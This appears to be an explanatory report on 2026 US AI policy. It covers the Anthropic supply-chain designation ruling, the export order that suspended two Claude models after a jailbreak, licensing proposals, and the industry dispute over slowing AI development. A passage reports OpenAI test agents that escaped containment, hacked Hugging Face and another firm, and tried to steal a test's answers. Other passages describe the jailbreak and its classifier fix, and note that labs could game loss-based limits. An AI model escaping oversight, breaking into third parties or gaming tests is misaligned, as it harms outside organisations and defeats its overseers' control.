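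The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. The majority read "manipulate" to mean controlling a product skilfully and "deny" to mean declining to provide a function. Its test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also excused Hegseth's failure to warn Anthropic beforehand, because he had since heard the company's objections and rejected them.

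Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", in a list beginning with "sabotage", means something deceptive and hostile, and that Congress did not have in mind "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that, on the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic must accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. The technology trade group CCIA, which had filed a brief for Anthropic, agrees with her and objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling confuses open licensing terms with sabotage.

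### How far the rulings conflict

Both rulings can stand because they apply different definitions. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which requires an adversary. The majority's best evidence is that the 2018 law doesn't contain the word "adversary", while Henderson's is the wording around "manipulate". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, sides with Henderson, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it was worried about.

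The courts disagree more sharply about why Hegseth acted. Lin found that he was punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that he excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and would have done so whatever the company said about AI regulation. The record partly supports both findings. On 24 February Hegseth tied his threat only to the contract term, which fits the appeals court's account. But a contract dispute with the military does not explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude, or why Michael listed hostile press coverage among the risks. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion, not the broader penalties that most suggest retaliation.

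Lin and Katsas also differ on how much control Anthropic has over a model after delivery. Lin stressed that a deployed model does not change, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement before approving it. Katsas answered that the military cannot use systems "trapped in amber" because it will need new versions, which Anthropic trains. The military would depend on any developer for new versions, and testing may not reveal everything that developer has trained into a model. Anthropic differed from other developers in its willingness to insist on its terms, so the majority's reasoning could apply to any supplier that does the same.

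On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

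### Elected governments and private suppliers

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". There is a good argument for this view, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's directors. The military may also build a general-purpose model into many tools. If every supplier set its own forbidden uses, officers would have to know which company's model was in each tool and what that company prohibited.

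The Pentagon feared that this could go wrong in the middle of an operation. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested the military call them in real time if it needed an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it. Still, a commander could reasonably prefer a supplier that does not ask about operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues more generally that a company may decline the government's business, but a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses.

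This is a strong argument for buying from someone else, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department "may choose its contractors" and negotiate its own terms. But it is a poor argument for a boycott, because a company has no real choice about accepting a contract if the government can ruin it for declining.

Anthropic's case is easiest to make for autonomous weapons, because there it rests on what Claude can do. Anthropic had tested Claude and thought it would make mistakes that kill people. A supplier can state such a limit without trying to command the military, as an aircraft manufacturer does when it states a maximum load. The military could run its own tests and disagree, but it could not make Anthropic vouch for a use the company considered unsafe. International rules on autonomous weapons are still being negotiated, so a supplier cannot just cite them instead.

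The objection to mass surveillance depends more on the state of the law. An "all lawful uses" standard protects people only as well as the law does, and the executive branch usually judges first what is lawful, often in secret. Agencies can already buy Americans' location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. Until recently they lacked the staff to combine such records into a profile of each person, but AI could do much of that work. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) argued that a supplier's limits matter because existing law does not protect Americans from AI surveillance.

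Even so, a company's terms are a weak safeguard for the public. Anthropic wrote its restrictions alone and had already dropped most of them at the Pentagon's request. The Americans it wanted to protect from surveillance had no part in that negotiation and could not have enforced the result. A supplier's refusal also achieves little if a competitor will take the work.

### Rival developers and Congress

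OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Hegseth's January order required the "any lawful use" clause in any contract for AI services, so OpenAI and Google presumably faced the same demand. Hegseth told Amodei that many other Pentagon suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. By the summer the Pentagon was deploying both companies' models on classified networks, with little disruption by Michael's account.

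Some OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with what their companies were doing, or at least with what the government had done, and filed a brief for Anthropic in a personal capacity. 149 former judges, a group of retired senior officers and a group of Catholic theologians also filed briefs for Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists only one brief for the government, which Thayer wrote. Such briefs were the main formal way for outsiders to take part, but the D.C. Circuit's majority still ruled for the government.

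Congress had a smaller role in the designation than its powers suggest. Section 3252 requires the secretary to notify congressional committees but not to obtain their consent. Hegseth notified them by letter, but none of the letters described any less intrusive measure he had considered. Congress could settle the underlying dispute by legislating on whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or let it fire weapons unsupervised. Such a law would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it bought, and a later defence secretary could not negotiate it away.

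## The June 2026 export order: the US government suspends two models

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

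### From a restricted preview to a worldwide shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let attackers break in. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the model found flaws that human researchers had missed for decades in widely used systems. Anthropic thought the model was too dangerous for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to the US government and a few dozen security and technology companies, so that they could repair their software first.

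The administration had mostly left developers alone, but it began to take more interest in what they released. In May the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release, and renegotiated older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month the White House abruptly postponed an executive order on pre-release reviews. Trump signed a nearly identical one on 2 June, Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Lobbying had reportedly cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

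On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only Glasswing partners received it. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

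Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and suppliers, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, could access either model. HSF Kramer puts the deadline at 90 minutes. Reuters reported that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". He gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

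Americans were still legally free to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to identify them among hundreds of millions of users. Location doesn't establish citizenship, since someone logging in from Ohio may be Canadian. Anthropic had no time to build identity checks and faced prosecution if it guessed wrong, so it could comply only by shutting everyone out. According to HSF Kramer, it has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship.

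Two days later, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. The European Union, which had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, lost that access within days of Anthropic's offer. Anthropic did not sue, and its engineers met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 listed American companies and agencies, as reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to general sale the next day.

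The government restricted OpenAI's next model without issuing an order. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. At their request, it released the model on 26 June to only about 20 partners, each of which the government had to approve, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that such a process should not "become the long-term default". The Commerce Department's centre ran more tests, and OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had just seen what the Commerce Department could do to a competitor.

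### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department usually imposes export controls by publishing a rule. It can also privately send a company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and requires the company to get a licence for certain exports. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, sometimes as a first step towards a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

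The law also treats some disclosures inside the United States as exports. Under the "deemed export" rule, an engineer in California who shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague in the same office has exported it to India. A foreign employee of Anthropic could therefore need a licence to use the company's own model, even in its San Francisco office.

Lutnick cited two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. The second, a regulation, covers goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking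 abilities gave some basis for fearing this, but it knows of no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner in every country.

A more basic doubt is whether using a model remotely counts as an export at all. A customer sends text to a data centre and gets text back, but the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, never leave. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised that remote use of software was not an export if the provider transferred no code or technology, and companies have relied on that advice since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

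In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026) nevertheless thought the government had a plausible case. He pointed out that export law fits a model's weights best, but customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff. The government could also argue that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to stop the dangerous ones. The legality of the order therefore depended partly on how serious the jailbreak was.

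No court ruled on whether the order was legal while it was in force. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it, arguing among other things that Lutnick had exceeded his powers. Lutnick later lifted the order, which left little for a judge to block.

### How serious the jailbreak was

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's account, as described by Rozenshtein. He said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that officials turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences (Axios' *Scoop*). According to Semafor, the government also worried that Anthropic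 had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

Anthropic said the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company tested the Amazon findings and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do this too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither of Anthropic's two public statements mentions a request to withdraw the model before Lutnick's letter arrived.

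Anthropic's evidence is stronger because the company named the models it tested, while the government published nothing comparable. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the jailbreak could still be dangerous even though weaker models found the same flaws, because the same technique might have worked on harder targets that only Fable 5 could attack. Anthropic denies this, saying that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Still, only safeguards kept Fable 5's customers from using a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell them, so officials had reason to take even a small gap in those safeguards seriously.

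Anthropic added a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported their view of the old safeguards correctly, it is hard to see why the danger required an overnight shutdown.

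Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He acknowledged that no interagency review had taken place and said none was required, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences, but the bureau can send an "is informed" letter without their agreement. Kessler would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. He told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which he attributed to the testing centre. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials increasingly make major policy in private letters to single companies instead of writing public rules that apply to everyone.

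### Voluntary testing before release

Trump's order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register, gave security agencies the main role in future reviews. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of how well they can hack. A participating developer can ask for this decision while a model is still in development, give the government early access, and help choose the trusted partners who receive the model next.

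Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in August officials presented a detailed framework at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, but refused to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. It makes sense to keep the tests themselves secret, because developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. There seems to be less reason to keep the public from knowing which models the framework covers or who receives them early.

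According to leaked details reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, although a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either term. During a review, even the developer's employees would have limited access to the model. This would make the framework one of the few policies to restrict how a company uses an unreleased model internally. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Developers of open-weight models would avoid the review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

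The framework is voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that refuses a 30-day review therefore risks an export order with no time limit.

The testing centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and after Trump's order on terminology it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its remit has also changed. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it runs unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, compares American with foreign models,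 and represents the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

The centre's annual budget of $10 million is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has no permanent director. The administration hired one in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. In October the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the White House science and cybersecurity directors (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). Supporters think the move could bring the centre influence and money, while critics fear the White House could suppress findings that embarrass the industry.

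The public already sees few of those findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that in June officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they carried out Trump's order. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish what it could, because other researchers build on its work and it had exposed security flaws in Chinese models. The centre has continued to publish some work. NIST lists draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful or difficult tasks, and the centre has assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released after the reported pause. More information is public about its recent tests of that model than about its tests of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6.

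### The case for a licensing law

A few days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government stop the release of a dangerous model. He explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he had earlier supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety practices, because nobody yet knew which risks to regulate, but he now thought Mythos Preview had made the risks plain. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before airlines can fly them.

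Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tester would be either a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. It would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model only if it posed unacceptable risks in these areas. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights from theft and promptly report safety incidents.

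The best argument for a licensing law is that the government can already stop a release, as it showed in June, and a law would set rules for using that power. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), five Democratic senators asked the administration what standards it applied, which officials decided, and whether a company could see the evidence, answer it and appeal. A licensing law could settle these questions in advance. Congress would have to debate it in public, and a court could check whether officials had followed it. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

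Opponents worry that officials would use the power to punish companies they dislike. When Lutnick issued his order, Anthropic was already on the Pentagon's blacklist, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. GPT-5.6 was restricted two weeks later, which makes it less likely that officials were simply targeting Anthropic, though OpenAI received a request rather than an order. Amodei wants protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Independent testing of four defined risks would help, but someone in government would still decide which risks are unacceptable.

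A licensing system could also favour the largest developers, which can most easily afford to comply. Sacks kept licensing out of the June order for this reason, according to Axios. Anthropic has a conflict of interest in supporting licensing, because it would be among the companies that benefit. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the administration is already creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors, and that it is more arbitrary than Biden's policy.

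Delay does harm because developers now release new models within weeks of each other, whereas certifying a new airliner takes years. It also keeps the best models from the people who need them to defend computer systems. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions and that early rules can create work without reducing risk. Customers may also turn to Chinese models. The five senators noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June order. They still wanted a law, because customers can plan for a review of fixed length more easily than for a sudden shutdown.

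The loss of foreign researchers is the strongest objection to using export law. Rozenshtein warned that controls on a model could lock out employees needed to repair its safeguards, and over time make it much harder for American developers to recruit abroad. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees after two weeks. A licensing law could avoid the problem by regulating who may buy a model but not who may work on it. But Chatham House points out that blocking models just before release does not slow the development of more capable ones. A company that failed to get a licence could still use the model internally, including to build the next one.

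## The 2026 dispute over slowing AI development

On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, together with Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. President Trump rejected the idea the next day. The dispute was about pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier models become more capable without stopping development. By early December the companies had signed a voluntary safety accord and proposed ways to measure a limit, but they had not agreed on one.

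### The Hugging Face breach and the employees' statement

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were trying to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test OpenAI had set them. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, contained it and told law enforcement before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible.

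OpenAI deactivated one of the two models involved, an unreleased research prototype, and Sam Altman said the company had paused its own training. Some outside experts thought the incident might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has promised to stop development until it has better controls, but OpenAI did not confirm this. The promise was voluntary, so only OpenAI could decide whether it applied.

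A week later, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. The programmer Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. About 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind, according to a rough count quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Musk's company xAI was absent from the list.

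The signatories asked only that the US government support international work on "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They argued that society might need more time, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, propose a speed, or say who should decide when to use the tools. Their request was much weaker than the ban on superintelligence that another open letter had demanded in 2025.

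Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, thought the wording much too soft. The statement opens with the hope that AI "could help create a dramatically better future". Soares compared this to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse and begin their joint announcement by praising the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz agreed that the danger was greater than the statement suggested, but thought fewer people would have signed if the language had been stronger. Because the wording was vague, people signed for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wanted labs to coordinate a slowdown in order to survive, while his colleague Dean Ball did not know whether one would ever be necessary.

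The idea was older than the companies' support for it. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for labs to stop together when tests reveal dangerous abilities, cites a survey in which 93 percent of 51 experts thought labs should pause in that situation. Anthropic had called for a global pause mechanism in June, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the employees' statement, which Altman said OpenAI had helped to word.

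### The calls of 12 September and Trump's answer

On 3 September, the sponsors of frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California asked the labs to negotiate an agreement on the pace of AI development that outsiders could verify. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) said they were asking companies to act because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond, though they still wanted legislation.

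Days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". On 11 September Bloomberg reported that Altman had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other labs, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026).

Amodei published his essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", at 10 a.m. the next day. He warned that a rogue AI agent might be able to take over the entire internet within six months. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but thought the details needed work (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

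ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the plan, which ranged from a step one company could take by itself to a treaty between hostile governments. Anthropic would give outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops so they could watch its safety practices as closely as employees can. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. The leading labs would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from the United States and other democracies. Amodei also wanted agreements with authoritarian governments. He thought it would be easiest to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, harder to require testing before release, and hardest to set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

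Trump dismissed the calls to slow AI development on 13 September, while in Ireland. He allowed that guardrails were possible, but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen, and told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. He also threatened the companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development, according to Austin. On 19 September he promised an "AI Force" to look for bad actors and wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, according to Japan Today's *Trump says he will not tolerate attempts to slow AI growth*.

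Each lab could still slow down on its own. Trump's adviser David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to do so without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

On 18 September, AI subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to coordinate a slowdown, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Ma, 2026, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*).

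Antitrust law protects customers by making companies compete. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include agreements to improve products more slowly as well as agreements to raise prices. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls. An agreement among AI labs to delay better models looks similar, except that the labs would say the delay protects the public.

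Good intentions may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow development. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978 and held that the argument that competition itself is unsafe should be made to Congress.

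Antitrust law hinders some parts of Amodei's plan much less than others. A lab may slow down on its own, and rivals may jointly ask the government for regulation. Letting evaluators in does not restrict what anyone sells. Altman could therefore reasonably say that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety, and Amodei could reasonably ask the federal government for one before agreeing to limit the pace of development. The subscribers would also have to prove that the companies had made an agreement, because executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily made one.

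An antitrust waiver from the administration would protect the companies only partially, because officials can promise not to prosecute but private plaintiffs could still sue for three times their losses. Congress could remove that risk with a statute, but it would then have to decide which limits served the public and which merely protected the companies from competition.

### The White House accord

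On 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House, and they signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signatories were Amodei, Musk for xAI, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

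1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that the company acts on them.

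Banks use similar layers of checks, and such checks would have been useful in July, when Hugging Face noticed the escaped agents before OpenAI did. But government examiners also inspect banks, and the accord has no equivalent. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duties or penalties. The fourth layer would also be more independent at some companies than at others. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace the directors who are supposed to supervise him.

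None of the four layers limits how capable models may become or how quickly. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks described it as companies "accepting responsibility". On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders. An outside auditor might have taken those warnings more seriously, but the accord would not have let it force the company to act on them.

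The morning after the signing, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), revealed that his agency had been investigating possible harms to consumers across the AI industry for weeks. Several signatories were among its targets. Days later Trump appointed Ferguson to the Super Intelligence Force, which manages the government's relationship with the same companies.

Austin suspects that the administration wants to keep the companies unsure of their legal risk. On this reading, the accord works as a "soft antitrust waiver" for meetings the White House approves of, while the FTC, which also enforces antitrust law, remains a threat if the companies use those meetings to arrange a slowdown. An FTC official did say that the United States needed "to win this SI race absolutely". But the inquiry concerns harm to consumers, which the agency routinely investigates, and the FTC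 opened it before the accord existed. Whatever the FTC's motive, the companies face much the same risk because no statute specifies which kinds of cooperation are legal.

### An industry regulator without a government behind it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. According to Austin, they modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers.

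FINRA shows that an industry can pay for and run an effective regulator, but it relies heavily on government power. The law requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to join. FINRA can fine or expel members, and expulsion usually puts a firm out of that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can step in if FINRA is too lenient.

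No federal agency oversees SAFA the way the SEC oversees FINRA. Its members write and fund the rules they agree to obey. A lab that disliked a ruling could leave and go on training models, and no public official could correct a standard that the founders had written to suit themselves. Still, the three companies understand the tests better than anyone likely to replace them, and they can start without waiting for Congress. If Congress later required every frontier developer to join and gave a federal agency powers like the SEC's, SAFA could become a regulator like FINRA.

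### Measuring a limit

Limiting the speed of AI development requires a way to measure it. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before, and lower is better. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. A model that predicts perfectly has a perplexity of 1. If it gives the correct token a probability of one half every time, its perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

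Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, which the company measures on its internal source code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. Small differences in loss can therefore matter a great deal: if these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 between GPT-3.5 and the mathematical breakthroughs.

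Pachocki suggested that labs adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such limits are usually based on compute, but loss has the advantage of also reflecting better training methods. If a lab learned to train the same model with half the chips, it would fall under a compute cap, but the model's loss would still reflect how good it was.

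On 30 November Altman and Brockman made the broader case for limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that labs should agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only as safeguards improve and people become more capable. They wrote that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They said they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (quoted in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

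Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he did not think a limit could be based on loss alone. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out his three objections.

His main argument is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for solving problems, which can make it much more capable without improving its loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable.

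Kaplan thinks labs could also cheat by adjusting their training so that the reported loss got worse while the model stayed as strong, and that this would take almost no extra resources. If a limit covered only pretraining, labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

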